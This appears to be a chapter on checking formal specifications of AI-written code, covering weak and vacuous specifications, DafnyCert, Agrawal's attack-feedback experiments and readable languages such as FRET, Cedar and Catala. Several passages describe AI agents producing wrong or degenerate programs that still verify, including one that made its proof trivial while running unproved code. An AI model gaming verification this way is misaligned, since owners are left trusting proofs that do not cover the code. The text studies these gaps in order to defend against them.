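The full specification of `Maximum` is strong. It becomes weak without the membership clause, vacuous if the precondition requires a list of negative length, and infeasible if the precondition allows the empty list. A specification can also be both weak and infeasible. If `Maximum` has no precondition and requires only that the result be in the list, it permits two answers for `[1, 2]` and none for the empty list.

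A specification is "weak" here if it allows several outputs for the same input. This doesn't necessarily mean it accepts a program its owner would reject, because the owner may want to allow all of those outputs. For example, someone who asks for the route with the fewest stops may not care which of two equally short routes the program returns. A strong specification can still require the wrong answer every time.

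| | Owner is happy with every permitted output | Owner would reject a permitted output |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | the full specification of `Maximum` | a specification that asks for the minimum by mistake |
| **Weak in DafnyCert's sense** | any route with the fewest stops | `Maximum` without the membership clause |

Silva and colleagues call their labels intrinsic because the labels depend only on the specification, not on what anyone wanted. But a weak specification can't fully capture a request that has only one right answer.

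### Certificates of strength and weakness

DafnyCert backs each label with a certificate, a file that anyone can check again with Dafny.

A certificate of strength contains a short method that calls the original method twice with the same input and claims that the two results are equal. Dafny relies only on the specification at each call, so it can prove the claim only if the specification itself forces the results to match:

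∀x, y, y′. P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) ∧ Q(x, y′) → y = y′

The lemma in Debian's copy of `Maximum` proves the same fact for that one specification. Dafny sometimes needs help with the proof. In one example, the specification fixes every element of an output list, but Dafny doesn't conclude that the two lists are equal until someone adds a few lines pointing this out.

The formula also holds for a specification that permits no output, so the certificate includes the original method and its proof, which shows that at least one program meets the specification. DafnyCert checks for vacuity by trying to prove a false statement from the same assumptions. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other and the tool rejects the certificate. Otherwise, the precondition is probably satisfiable, though Dafny may have failed to find a contradiction.

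A certificate of weakness contains a second program that verifies against the same specification as the original, and an input on which the two programs return different outputs. For example, one method takes the heights of a ladder's rungs and the longest step a climber can make, and should return the smallest number of rungs to add so that the climber can reach the top. The benchmark had labelled its specification strong, but the postcondition requires only that the result not be negative. DafnyCert replaced the method's body with a line that returns 0, and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

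The certificate proves that the two outputs differ and that the specification permits both, but not which one is right. If the original program had a bug, the replacement might be the correct one.

To find the second program, DafnyCert makes small changes to the original, such as swapping two elements or adding one to a result, and keeps the versions that still verify. It then runs them and the original on up to 200 generated inputs. The most efficient change was also the crudest, replacing the body with default values such as 0 or an empty list. In a sample with 431 weak specifications, this exposed about 69% of them with 0.6% of the changed programs that the full search would generate. Checking whether a program that only returns default values would pass is therefore a good first step for an owner who has five minutes.

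A separate validator checks every certificate, so an untrusted AI system can write certificates too. The validator confirms that the method and specification are unchanged, rejects unproved assumptions and then runs Dafny. DafnyCert's search left 340 methods without a certificate. Silva and colleagues completed four by hand and gave the other 336 to an agent running Claude Sonnet 5, which produced a valid certificate for each at an average cost of $0.27.

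### Results on 3,910 methods

The methods came from two benchmarks, Dafny-Synthesis and VeriEquivBench. DafnyCert's search certified 91.3% of them automatically.

| | Strong | Weak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified automatically | 515 | 3,055 | 3,570 |
| Certified by hand or by the agent | 72 | 268 | 340 |
| All methods | 587 | 3,323 | 3,910 |

85% of the specifications permit more than one output. This figure doesn't estimate how many verified programs have faulty specifications, because some of these tasks may have several good answers, and a language model wrote a deliberately weak specification for each problem in VeriEquivBench.

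The benchmarks' own labels are more informative. In the VeriEquivBench files that contain a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labeled "strong" (70.2%) turned out to be weak. The label means only that the model was trying to write a strong specification. The share is probably higher than it would be for everything the model wrote, because the dataset contains only methods that verify, and methods with weak specifications are easier to verify.

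Human annotators labelled the 218 methods from Dafny-Synthesis and did much better. Of the 185 specifications they judged strong, 19 (about 10%) were weak in DafnyCert's sense. They were judging whether each specification captured the task, so they may have been right about some of the 19. They also called one specification weak although it permits only a single output, and they were right, because that output isn't what the task asked for.

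### Specification bugs in real systems

Benchmark exercises are short and their authors often write them quickly. Specification bugs also occur in systems that verification experts built with care.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which keeps data consistent across several servers. In more than eight months of work, they found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk, three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications. They found none in the verified protocols themselves, so the proofs seem to have been effective.

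One of the two specification bugs was in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver the same message twice, so a server has to recognise a repeated request and ignore the second copy. Otherwise, a client's single request to add 1 to a counter could add 2. IronFleet's code handled repeated requests correctly, but its specification didn't require this. Silva and colleagues report that the researchers disabled the protection with a small patch, and the faulty program still verified. A gap like this can go unnoticed for years because the software works correctly until somebody changes it. An AI system asked to simplify the code could remove the protection in good faith, and the program would still verify.

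In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024) found ten specification bugs in six open-source verified projects, with at least one in each. The projects included a logic solver and an encryption library for Amazon Web Services. They also describe how Notional Finance discovered in January 2022 that a deployed, verified smart contract would let someone spend the same funds twice. Part of the contract's specification was vacuous, which people who inspected it by hand had missed.

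Unlike DafnyCert, which changes the program, IronSpec keeps the program fixed and changes the specification. If the program also meets a stronger version of its specification, the original version permits something that the program never does. For instance, the correct code for `Maximum` would still verify if someone added the missing membership clause, which suggests that the clause belongs in the specification. Goldweber and colleagues chose to change specifications because they are shorter than programs and a tool can often determine which of two specifications is stronger.

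A person needs to interpret a hint like this, because the program may just do more than its owner asked for. The method can also miss a bug that the specification and the program share, because the program then does nothing that a stronger specification would single out. This limitation is serious when one AI system wrote both.

### How feedback affects AI attackers

Language models can attack a specification more imaginatively than a tool that makes small changes to existing code. But most coding agents work in a loop, fixing the errors that the compiler, verifier and tests report. *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (Agrawal, 2026) tested whether this loop helps or hinders a model asked to find a wrong program.

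He took 12 programming-contest functions with Verus specifications and removed one postcondition from each. The model saw the task in English and the weakened specification, and had to write a Rust expression that met the specification but not the task. A wrong program counted as certified only if it passed four tests:

1. It verifies against the weakened specification.
2. It no longer verifies when the missing postcondition is restored.
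3. It compiles and runs.
4. It gives a wrong answer on at least one official test case.

One of the tasks, Codeforces problem 271A, gives a year and asks for the next year whose digits are all different. For 1987, the answer is 2013. If the specification didn't require the first such year, a model could satisfy it with a program that always returns 9876, which has four different digits and comes after every year the problem allows as input.

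Four models from different families, including Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2, each tried every task three times, for a total of 144 episodes for each method of attack. Each episode allowed three calls to the model.

| Method of attack | Episodes with a certified wrong program |
|---|---|
| Three independent attempts without feedback | 85 (59.0%) |
| One attempt and two revisions, with placeholder feedback | 71 (49.3%) |
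| One attempt and two revisions, with real feedback | 39 (27.1%) |
| First independent attempt only | 38 (26.4%) |

Real feedback cut the success rate by more than half, even though the instruction was still to produce a wrong program. Independent attempts did better in all four model families and on 11 of the 12 tasks. The placeholder version of the feedback had the same structure but marked every check as "not evaluated". It recovered 22 of the 32 percentage points lost, so most of the loss came from the content of the feedback and the rest from revising an old attempt instead of starting from scratch.

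Syntax errors explain a small part of the difference. Models in the feedback loop produced more code that didn't parse, but when Agrawal repaired the syntax automatically, independent attempts still led 63.2% to 36.1%.

The title's claim that feedback "erases" evidence goes slightly too far. Agrawal's software chose the best of the three candidates in each episode, so a good attack from the first call should have survived the two revisions. The feedback loop did about as well as a single attempt, which suggests the revisions added almost nothing. The models may have treated a failed test as something to fix, because that is nearly always what it means in their training, but the experiment doesn't show why the revisions failed.

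Agrawal then tested whether the wrong programs helped a model repair weakened specifications. The model received a weakened specification, a wrong program and a test that the program failed, and it proposed a stronger specification. Claude Sonnet 5 then tried three times to implement each of 16 tasks.

| Specification given to the implementer | Successful programs, of 48 |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 14 (29.2%) |
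| Repaired with a wrong program from the feedback loop | 30 (62.5%) |
| Repaired with a wrong program found without feedback | 37 (77.1%) |
| The same method, run again two days later | 39 (81.3%) |
| Complete original | 44 (91.7%) |

Of the 48 programs, 42 verified against the weakened specification, but only 14 still verified when the missing postcondition was restored. The implementer had example tests in its prompt, so it wasn't relying on the specification alone.

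The repair results favour the attacks made without feedback. For three tasks, however, the feedback loop had found at most one certified wrong program, and its repairs used the best candidate available. The experiment also had no group in which a model tried to strengthen the specification without seeing a wrong program. The repairing model had the task in English and could have noticed the missing clause from that alone, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the wrong programs contributed.

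The harmful effect of feedback did not appear in Agrawal's other experiments. In Dafny, the strongest models succeeded nearly every time under either method, and a Qwen model did slightly better with feedback (23 of 24) than without (21 of 24). On 24 tasks in Lean, models solved 14 of 48 cases with feedback and 12 with independent attempts. The effect may be specific to Verus, or to the short Rust expressions the models had to write. The Verus result comes from 12 tasks and one author, so it needs repeating before anyone designs a workflow around the exact figures.

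### Separating the attacker from the repairer

Agrawal recommends storing and certifying the wrong program before any repair begins. That advice is sound even if feedback does no harm outside Verus, because attacking and repairing have opposite goals. An attacker needs the verifier to accept a wrong program, while a repairer uses the verifier's rejections to correct it. A system that does both in one loop may turn its wrong program into a correct one and report success, leaving a gap in the specification that the next implementer can exploit.

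Keeping the wrong program also gives the owner a specific case to judge. If a single system finds and closes the gap, the owner receives a longer specification without the example that explains the new clause, and may not know whether the clause is right.

The attacker shouldn't be the implementer either, because an implementer gains more from using a gap than from reporting it. A separate attacker can earn a reward for each certified program that the owner rejects as wrong. But it must not be able to edit the specification, or it could create the gaps it reports.

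A repaired specification needs checking too, because it must reject the wrong program and still accept a correct one. Suppose that an AI system responds to the program that adds up absolute values by proposing a clause that requires the result to be less than that total. The clause rejects that program, but no program can now satisfy the specification on the list containing only 7, because the result would have to be both at least 7 and less than 7. Once a repair passes this check, the attacker should try again, because the specification may still accept similar wrong programs.

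The wrong programs remain useful after the repair. In *VeriScale*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used them to build harder tests for VERINA, the Lean benchmark. They had several models write specifications, then asked a more capable model to act as a "red team" and write programs that exploited them. They kept an output only if it was wrong and one of the specifications accepted it. On the enlarged benchmark, the share of tasks for which GPT-5.5 wrote a passing specification fell from 68.78% to 44.44%. The new benchmark also has many more ordinary tests, so the attacks don't account for the whole drop. However, the red team had not attacked any of GPT-5.5's specifications. If one author's specification accepts a wrong program, another's may well accept it too, so a team should keep the wrong programs it finds and test every new version of the specification against them.

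### Correct programs that are too slow

Comparing outputs can't catch a program that gives the right answer too late to be useful. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) reports several such programs from a benchmark of 43 Lean projects in which agents write the code and proofs for fixed specifications.

One project solves assignment problems, such as giving each of n workers one of n jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference program uses the Hungarian algorithm, which is fast but hard to reason about, and is 409 lines long. Three agents replaced it with a 164-line program that lists every possible assignment and picks the cheapest. All three proved that their program met all 19 specifications, but none could prove more than 12 when they had to use the Hungarian algorithm.

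For n workers there are n! assignments. With eight workers that is 40,320, which a computer can check almost instantly. With 20 workers it is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which would take 77 years to check at a billion assignments a second. Ye and colleagues call the replacement behaviourally correct but unusable in production.

Whether this is a degenerate implementation depends on the owner. A small business that assigns eight drivers to eight vans would be right to prefer the simple program, which has a shorter proof and is easier to maintain, but an airline would reject it. As with the linear search that Li and colleagues describe, the specification doesn't cover running time, so the agents broke no rule.

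Choosing easier code was sometimes reasonable. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with an easier one. In two of them, the agents replaced a hand-written sorting or merging routine with one from Lean's standard library, as an experienced programmer might. Across all five cases, agents proved 250 specifications with their own code and 201 with the reference code.

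An owner who cares about speed could write a specification that limits the number of steps the program takes, but proving that a program stays within the limit can be much harder than proving that its answer is right. For most software it is more practical to run the program on inputs of realistic size with a time limit. The owner can also ask the attacker for the slowest program that verifies. If that program would take 77 years to run, the owner knows that the proof doesn't protect against slow programs and that the time limit must do so instead.

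Ye and colleagues also found a program that gave correct outputs but whose proof didn't cover the code that ran. An agent had to write a function that finds the path with the lowest total weight through a network. It defined the function as "whatever answer satisfies the specification", which makes the proof trivial but gives no way to compute the answer. It then used a Lean feature that substitutes different code at run time to run a real path-finding algorithm instead. The outputs matched the reference on 20,440 generated networks, but the proof would not have caught a bug in that algorithm. A stronger specification wouldn't have helped, and code submitted to the benchmark can no longer use the feature.

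### When the search finds nothing

A certified wrong program proves that a specification has a gap, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the specification is strong. For 32 methods, DafnyCert couldn't prove that the specification was strong, and every altered program failed to verify. Yet 21 of those 32 specifications were weak. The search missed their gaps because it tried only the kinds of change it was built to make.

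Of the 268 weak specifications it missed, 107 had preconditions so restrictive that it never generated a valid input. For another 96, it had at least 50 valid inputs and some altered programs that verified, but none of the inputs revealed a difference. The AI agent and the researchers later found certificates for all 268.

AI attackers also sometimes fail on easy tasks. Agrawal removed every requirement on the output from seven of his 12 tasks, so returning a constant such as 0 or `true` could be enough. The models still failed in 34 of 84 episodes without feedback.

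A failed search for a wrong program, like a failed search for a proof of equivalence, is stronger evidence when the searcher is good. If the owner starts with a 50% chance that the specification has a gap, a failed search by an attacker that finds 59% of gaps lowers it to 29%. If the attacker finds only 27% of gaps, the chance is still 42%. Repeating the search helps less than these rates suggest, because some gaps are harder to find than others. On Agrawal's hardest task, models without feedback succeeded in only two of 12 episodes, so three failures in a row would be quite likely.

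A different attacker may find faults that the first one missed. Ye and colleagues had two AI agents look for specifications that were impossible to meet or that conflicted with the reference code. One agent found 33 faults and the other found 30, with 25 in common, so together they found 38. If the agents' successes were statistically independent, the estimated total would be 33 × 30 / 25 ≈ 40 faults, leaving about two undiscovered. But similar agents tend to miss the same faults, so the true number is probably higher. An owner with two attackers can make the same estimate, as long as they treat it as a minimum.

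When a request has only one right answer, a certificate of strength is much better than another failed search for a wrong program, because it covers every possible program. Once Dafny has proved that the full specification of `Maximum` allows only one output for each input, no program that verifies can return anything else. The owner then only has to check on a few well-chosen inputs that this output is the intended one.

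When several outputs are acceptable, no certificate of strength exists, but the owner can prove smaller facts. Goldweber and colleagues recommend short proofs about particular cases, much like unit tests. For a route planner, the owner could pick two towns whose shortest connection has three stops and use the verifier to prove that the specification excludes every route with four. If that proof fails, the owner can then try to prove that the specification permits a particular four-stop route. If this second proof succeeds, it confirms the bug before anyone writes the route planner.

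## Languages that let domain experts own the specification

A transport planner can judge whether a route between two towns makes too many stops, but probably can't read the formula that defines a valid route. The planner has to trust a programmer or an AI system about what the formula means. Someone who approves a specification without being able to judge it owns it in name only. One remedy is to write the specification in a language that domain experts can read.

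A controlled natural language is a restricted form of English or another language with an exact translation into logic. FRETish, developed at NASA, is one. In FRETish the courier company's surcharge rule might be:

`If weight_kg > 20 the billing_system shall immediately satisfy surcharge`

A policy language is a small formal language for one kind of decision, such as who may open a file. It looks more like code, but its vocabulary comes from the domain.

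Free text is easiest to write, but a language model then has to translate it into logic. The verifier uses the translation, which the owner still can't read. Comparing several translations, as researchers did for Amazon's safety properties, reduces the chance of choosing a bad one but doesn't make the formula more readable.

Many researchers also use "controlled natural language" for restricted English that has no exact translation. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (Darif, El Boussaidi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 133 studies under this broader definition. A quarter reported no validation, another 35% offered only examples, and 21 reported use in industry.

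### One requirement in FRET

FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, is NASA's open-source editor for FRETish. In *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020) used FRET on a set of aerospace problems that came with requirements in plain English.

One of these requirements concerns an autopilot's roll hold mode, which has a target angle called the reference. If the aircraft is banked by more than 30 degrees when the mode engages, the reference must be 30 degrees in the same direction. The table shows the first and final versions of this requirement, with shortened variable names.

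| Field | What it settles | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | During which part of the run the requirement applies | left out, so the whole run | in roll_hold mode |
| Condition | What triggers it | if abs(roll) > 30 & engaged | left out, so the start of the scope |
| Component | Which part of the system must comply | Autopilot | Autopilot |
| Shall | That compliance is compulsory | shall | shall |
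| Timing | When the response must hold | immediately | immediately |
| Response | What must be true | reference = 30 * sign(roll) | abs(roll) > 30 => reference = 30 * sign(roll) |

Here `abs` gives the size of the bank angle and `sign` gives its direction as 1 or −1, so a bank of −35 degrees requires a reference of −30 degrees.

FRET translates each combination of scope, condition and timing into a formula of temporal logic, which describes how things change from one time step to the next. With φ for the condition and ψ for the response, the first version becomes

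H((φ ∧ (Y¬φ ∨ first)) → ψ)

H means "at every step so far", Y means "at the previous step", and "first" is true only at the first step. So the response has to hold only when the condition becomes true, or is true at the first step.

Mavridou and colleagues hadn't meant this. They noticed the problem in FRET's simulator, where a user can switch variables on and off and see whether the requirement still holds. When the condition stayed true for two steps, the formula required the response only at the first. Their second version required it at every step where the condition was true:

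H((|roll| > 30 ∧ engaged) → reference = 30 × sign(roll))

But the English refers to the moment when the mode engages. The final version says so through its scope:

H((mode ∧ (first ∨ Y¬mode)) → (|roll| > 30 → reference = 30 × sign(roll)))

The three versions make different demands on the same flight:

| Step | Roll hold mode | Roll | First version | Second version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
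| 1 | off | 35° | no demand | no demand | no demand |
| 2 | on | 35° | reference 30° | reference 30° | reference 30° |
| 3 | on | 35° | no demand | reference 30° | no demand |
| 4 | on | 20° | no demand | no demand | no demand |
| 5 | on | 35° | reference 30° | reference 30° | no demand |

This assumes that `engaged` stays true while the mode is on. If it were true only at the step when the mode switches on, all three versions would impose the same requirements. The word "engagement" was ambiguous because it can mean either the moment the mode switches on or the state of being on, and the authors had to choose one meaning to fill in the fields. The final version doesn't constrain the reference at step 3, so a separate requirement has to keep it from changing.

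FRET can also check whether any system could meet all the requirements in a set for every valid input. *FRET Tutorial* (Pressburger, 2022) gives an example from another autopilot. In its transition state, the autopilot must move to standby when the pilot is in control, and to normal operation when the system is supported and the sensor data are good. All these conditions can be true at once, but the autopilot can't enter both states. FRET finds the conflict, and the specification's owner has to decide which rule takes priority.

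Engineers usually write FRETish, often with help. In *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues report that developers on a NASA mission needed help with finer points of meaning at first, but learned quickly because their requirements followed recurring patterns. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) reports that an industrial partner working on an aircraft engine controller found the FRETish requirements "much more clear" than the originals. These reports are encouraging, but the users could consult specialists, and their opinions don't show how many mistakes they would have missed alone.

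Verification also requires someone to link names such as `reference` to variables in the real software. *From Natural Language Requirements to the Verification of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2023) describes how CERN, the particle physics laboratory, feeds FRET's formulas directly into its own verifier for industrial control programs. If an AI system writes the program and chooses the links, it could connect `reference` to a variable that has no effect on the aircraft. The owner should therefore control the links as well as the text.

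### EARS: templates without a fixed logic

The Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS), developed initially by Alistair Mavin, gives engineers five sentence patterns. For the courier company they might look like this:

| Pattern | Keyword | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquitous | none | The billing system shall store every parcel's weight. |
| Event-driven | When | When a clerk weighs a parcel, the billing system shall print a label. |
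| State-driven | While | While the scale is offline, the billing system shall refuse new parcels. |
| Optional feature | Where | Where a depot has a second scale, the billing system shall record both weights. |
| Unwanted behaviour | If, then | If the scale reports a negative weight, then the billing system shall alert the clerk. |

Lúcio, Rahman and colleagues note in *Just Formal Enough?* (2017) that Rolls-Royce and many other organisations use EARS. Its keywords have agreed roles, but the words between them are ordinary English. "When a parcel is heavy" fits the pattern without defining "heavy", so EARS alone isn't a controlled natural language in the strict sense, and a verifier can't prove code against it. Lúcio and colleagues built an editor that adds a glossary of permitted terms and, as far as possible, lets the user write only well-formed requirements. But Darif and colleagues found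 that 83% of the studies they reviewed had no way to enforce a domain vocabulary.

There is some evidence that EARS improves requirements. *On Systematically Building a Controlled Natural Language for Functional Requirements* (2020) cites an aviation case study in which EARS made requirements easier to understand and less ambiguous. *Knowledge-Assisted Reasoning of Model-Augmented System Requirements* (2021) attributes the power of EARS more to "mindset" than to syntax. Reserving "if" for unwanted events makes people discuss what should happen when something fails, which helps because naive assumptions about failure often lead them to omit critical requirements. EARS is therefore a good starting point for domain experts, but someone still has to turn the requirements into logic.

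### Cedar: permissions as policies

Cedar is Amazon's language for deciding who may do what in an application. Developers write policies, and the application asks Cedar's engine whether to allow each request. A policy that stops interns from creating lists in a to-do application could look like this:

```
forbid (
  principal in Role::"interns",
  action == Action::"CreateList",
  resource == Application::"TinyTodo"
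);
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the resource is what they want to act on. Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` policy applies and no `forbid` policy does.

*Cedar* (2024) reports that the language's developers modelled it in Lean and proved important properties of its design. Cedar can also translate policies into formulas for an SMT solver. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), this translation is sound, complete and decidable. In principle, then, the solver can always answer a question about the policies correctly.

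This makes it practical to check whether two sets of policies agree. After a developer reorganises the policies, a solver can check whether any request would get a different decision. If one would, the solver can produce that request, and a manager can decide what the outcome should be.

*Cedar* also compares the language with two open-source alternatives, OpenFGA and Rego. Cedar performed far better, and its developers judged its policies at least as readable. They call this judgment subjective, so the evidence that Cedar is fast is much stronger than the evidence that a non-programmer can own a Cedar policy.

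Cedar's engine runs the policy itself, so an AI system that writes the rest of the application can't satisfy the policy with a degenerate implementation. But the application code can still fail to call the engine or ignore its decision, and Cedar's proofs don't cover that code.

### Catala: statutes as programs

Catala is a language for laws that calculate something, such as a tax or a benefit. Statutes often give a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another. For example, Article 1 might set a tax of 20% and Article 5 might exempt households with an income below 10,000 euros. A programmer would normally combine the two in a single condition, making it hard to see which part came from which article.

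In Catala, each piece of code corresponds to one legal paragraph. The language uses prioritised default logic, in which a general rule applies unless a higher-priority exception overrides it. The code for Article 1 can therefore set the tax at 20% without mentioning the exemption, and the code for Article 5 is marked as an exception. If parliament raises the exemption limit to 12,000 euros, only the code for Article 5 has to change, and a lawyer can compare it with the new wording.

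*Catala* (2021) promises lawyers a formal language that captures their intent, and programmers a canonical implementation in the programming language of their choice. Its developers formalised the compilation method in the proof language F* and proved it correct. That proof covers the step from Catala to executable code. It cannot establish whether the Catala text matches the statute, which is a legal question, or how well lawyers can read the code, on which the promise to them depends.

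### Verifying AI-written code against a readable query

Cedar and Catala policies run directly, but when an AI writes the code in another language, a verifier has to compare that code with the readable text. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a verifier for Ansible, a language that administrators use to configure many remote computers from one controller.

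A request to copy a file from `/path/a` to `/path/b` can mean copying it within the remote computer, from the controller to the remote computer, or back again. The researchers meant the first. They gave the request to six language models, and all six copied the file from the controller. In Astrogator's query language, the writer can settle this by naming the computers:

`copy files with glob="*.war" from remote /tmp to controller /backup`

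The language lets users leave technical details out of the query. A user can write `install numpy` without knowing that the package is named `python3-numpy` on the Debian operating system, because Astrogator looks up the name in a knowledge base that the researchers filled by hand. The knowledge base is therefore part of the trusted base.

Queries also leave some choices open, such as who should own a new file. Astrogator accepts a program that makes these choices and can list what it assumed or added, so the user can object. This postpones part of the specification until the user can see a program, which is sensible when they wouldn't have thought of the question beforehand.

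Six models wrote ten programs for each of 21 tasks. The researchers judged nearly all of them by running tests, then compared the results with Astrogator's verdicts:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 277 (82.9%) | 57 |
| Incorrect programs | 70 | 856 (92.4%) |

About one in five of the programs Astrogator accepted was wrong. The proportion is high partly because the models, GPT-4 and five small open ones, got only 26.5% of the programs right. If newer models got 80% right and Astrogator's error rates stayed the same, only about 2% of the accepted programs would be wrong.

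Of the 70 wrong programs that Astrogator accepted, 49 came from one task, copying a file within the remote computer. A typical program copied the file from the controller instead, which works only if the controller has an identical file. Astrogator reported such assumptions, but no one reviewed them during the evaluation, so a careful user might have caught most of these errors. However, the researchers wrote all 21 queries themselves, so it is still unclear whether administrators would notice a wrong query.

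### Readable text with an unexpected meaning

The condition in the courier company's FRETish rule is a trigger, like the one in the autopilot's first version. Suppose each time step is one parcel, and a 25 kg parcel is followed by one of 30 kg. The weight was already over 20 kg at the previous step, so the rule doesn't require a surcharge on the second parcel. A program that adds the surcharge only to the first parcel would pass verification, and a manager could read the rule repeatedly without noticing the problem.

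Pressburger's tutorial has another example:

`If altitude_hold_selected the autopilot shall always satisfy maintain_altitude`

Here "always" means from the trigger onwards, so the autopilot must hold its altitude even after the pilot switches altitude hold off. If the timing is left out, FRETish defaults to "eventually", which is also surprising. Experience with one such language can mislead users of another, since "where" introduces an optional feature in EARS but a trigger in FRETish.

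Astrogator had the same problem with "if". One task was to create a file if it didn't already exist. Four programs that overwrote an existing file passed, because the query covered only the case where the file was missing and Astrogator allows extra actions. Three programs that always restarted a computer passed a query about restarting it when necessary. Councilman and colleagues suggest treating such a query as if it ended with an instruction to do nothing otherwise.

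In Cedar, errors can make a policy behave in ways its writer doesn't expect. Suppose a `forbid` policy blocks anyone whose record has `suspended` set to true, but some old records lack that field. Evaluating the policy for one of those users causes an error, so Cedar ignores the policy, and the user gets in if a `permit` policy applies. Cedar's validator can help policy writers avoid such mistakes, but the risk isn't visible in the policy's text.

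These examples are a serious objection to letting a domain expert approve a specification by reading it. The best reply is to show the expert what the text permits. NASA specialists misjudged a FRETish sentence and found out from a simulation, so a courier manager should see a simulation too. It would be enough to show two heavy parcels in a row, with no surcharge on the second. Designers can also change the parts of a language that readers keep misreading. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of FRETish that distinguishes "upon", for the moment when a condition becomes true, from "whenever", for every step at which it is true.

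### Properties that the language cannot state

The postcondition of `Maximum` applies to every element of a list. The FRETish expressions in Pressburger's tutorial include arithmetic, comparisons and logical connectives, but they have no way to write "for every element". An owner could write `satisfy is_maximum(m, xs)`, which is easy to read, but somebody would have to define `is_maximum` in another language. The requirement's meaning would then depend on a definition the owner can't follow.

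Mavridou and colleagues also ran into limits. Their logic couldn't capture some behaviour involving delays, so they referred to the models' internal variables, which works when the model already exists. If an AI system will write the code later, a requirement about an internal variable either fixes part of the design or refers to a variable that may never exist.

Specification languages can grow, but each addition gives the owner more to learn. According to *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), FRETish now has an optional field for probabilities. The language had 112 combinations of scope, condition and timing at the time of the Lockheed Martin study, and 160 in Pressburger's tutorial two years later.

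An owner may not need most of the combinations a language offers. Seven were enough for all the requirements that Mavridou and colleagues formalised. These languages seem to suit narrow domains best. Councilman and colleagues doubt that their approach would work for a general-purpose language such as Python, because queries would be either too limited or full of technical detail. If some of the software's requirements can't be expressed in the language, the expert can own those that can, and a specialist can write the rest and explain them with examples. The team should also list any requirements that nobody formalised, so that no one assumes the proof covers them.

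### When AI drafts the readable text

Many experts won't want to learn even a small language, but an AI system can draft the specification for them. The AI is then an author of the specification again, and if it also writes the code, it can weaken the requirements as easily in clear English as in logic. Councilman and colleagues expect language models to draft queries in future, but warn that nobody can trust a generated query until the user has checked it.

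3DGen goes furthest in this direction. Its AI agents read the prose of internet standards and write specifications in 3D, a language for data formats (Lahiri, 2026, *Intent Formalization*). A verified compiler turns these specifications into parsers, programs that read incoming data. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 standard formats. The agents can't cheat on the proof, but if they misread a standard, the compiler will produce a verified parser for the wrong format. 3DGen generates tests to help catch such mistakes.

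Mendoza and colleagues leave the decision with the user. Their system, ARTEMIS, uses a language model to split an English requirement into parts and propose several FRETish versions of each. The user confirms that nothing was lost or added in the split. ARTEMIS then shows short examples of system behaviour, and the user accepts or rejects each one.

Suppose the requirement is that an autopilot must pull up one step after it exceeds a sensor limit. The model proposes both "upon limit" and "whenever limit". In one example, the aircraft exceeds the limit at steps 1 and 2, but the autopilot pulls up only at step 2. This satisfies "upon limit" but violates "whenever limit", which also requires a pull-up at step 3. The user's answer about this example eliminates one of the two versions.

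ARTEMIS chooses examples that each eliminate about half the remaining candidates, so narrowing 16 candidates to one takes about four answers. An older method that compares candidates in pairs could need 15. Mendoza and colleagues report 1.57 times the translation accuracy of earlier systems. For requirements with more than ten candidates, validation effort fell by a factor of 2.52 on average.

Some evidence also suggests that people are good at answering such questions. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which shows programmers tests on which AI-written programs give different results and asks whether each test is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small, and developers may find examples easier to judge than a courier manager or a tax lawyer would.

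Because these examples compare drafts with each other, they can't reveal a mistake that all the drafts share. The owner should therefore write down a few boundary cases before seeing any draft, and check the chosen one against them.

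## What people still have to decide and review

People have to write down the owner's boundary cases and check a draft against them, because no verifier can do either, and they may soon have much more of this work. Kleppmann predicts that as AI automates proof, the hard part will become defining the specification, because someone still has to know whether the proved properties are the ones they cared about. He calls this progress, since writing a specification is "vastly easier and quicker" than writing a proof by hand. For seL4, the specification did take far less work than the proof.

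*The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-generated code, compares the specification with the program instead. It argues that a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often harder and longer to write than the application itself. Both claims can be true, but the second matters more to the owner once AI writes the proofs. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) gives it some support. The software fixes in its benchmark change 14 lines on average, while the median specification is 117 lines. Part of the difference may come from describing the code around each fix.

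Lahiri uses "intent formalisation" to mean translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a machine can check, from a few tests to a complete specification. He argues for interactive help because AI writes code faster than people can review it, and the code looks right even when it isn't. Only the user can say whether a specification is correct, so tools should check what they can automatically and ask the user only where a wrong guess is most likely.

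Even with such help, people may still have to choose what matters, settle ambiguity, judge whether the formal text is faithful, and approve changes.

### Choosing what matters

The owner has to decide which properties are worth proving. The courier company might want proof that every heavy parcel carries the surcharge, that nobody pays twice, or that one customer never sees another's address.

AI can prepare a list of candidate properties. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023) tested whether models could write useful postconditions from informal descriptions of code. The postconditions exposed 64 bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects, or about one in eight by Lahiri's account. For up to 75% of the functions, at least one of ten attempts was consistent with all the tests. An AI-written list will therefore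 contain valuable properties and some wrong ones.

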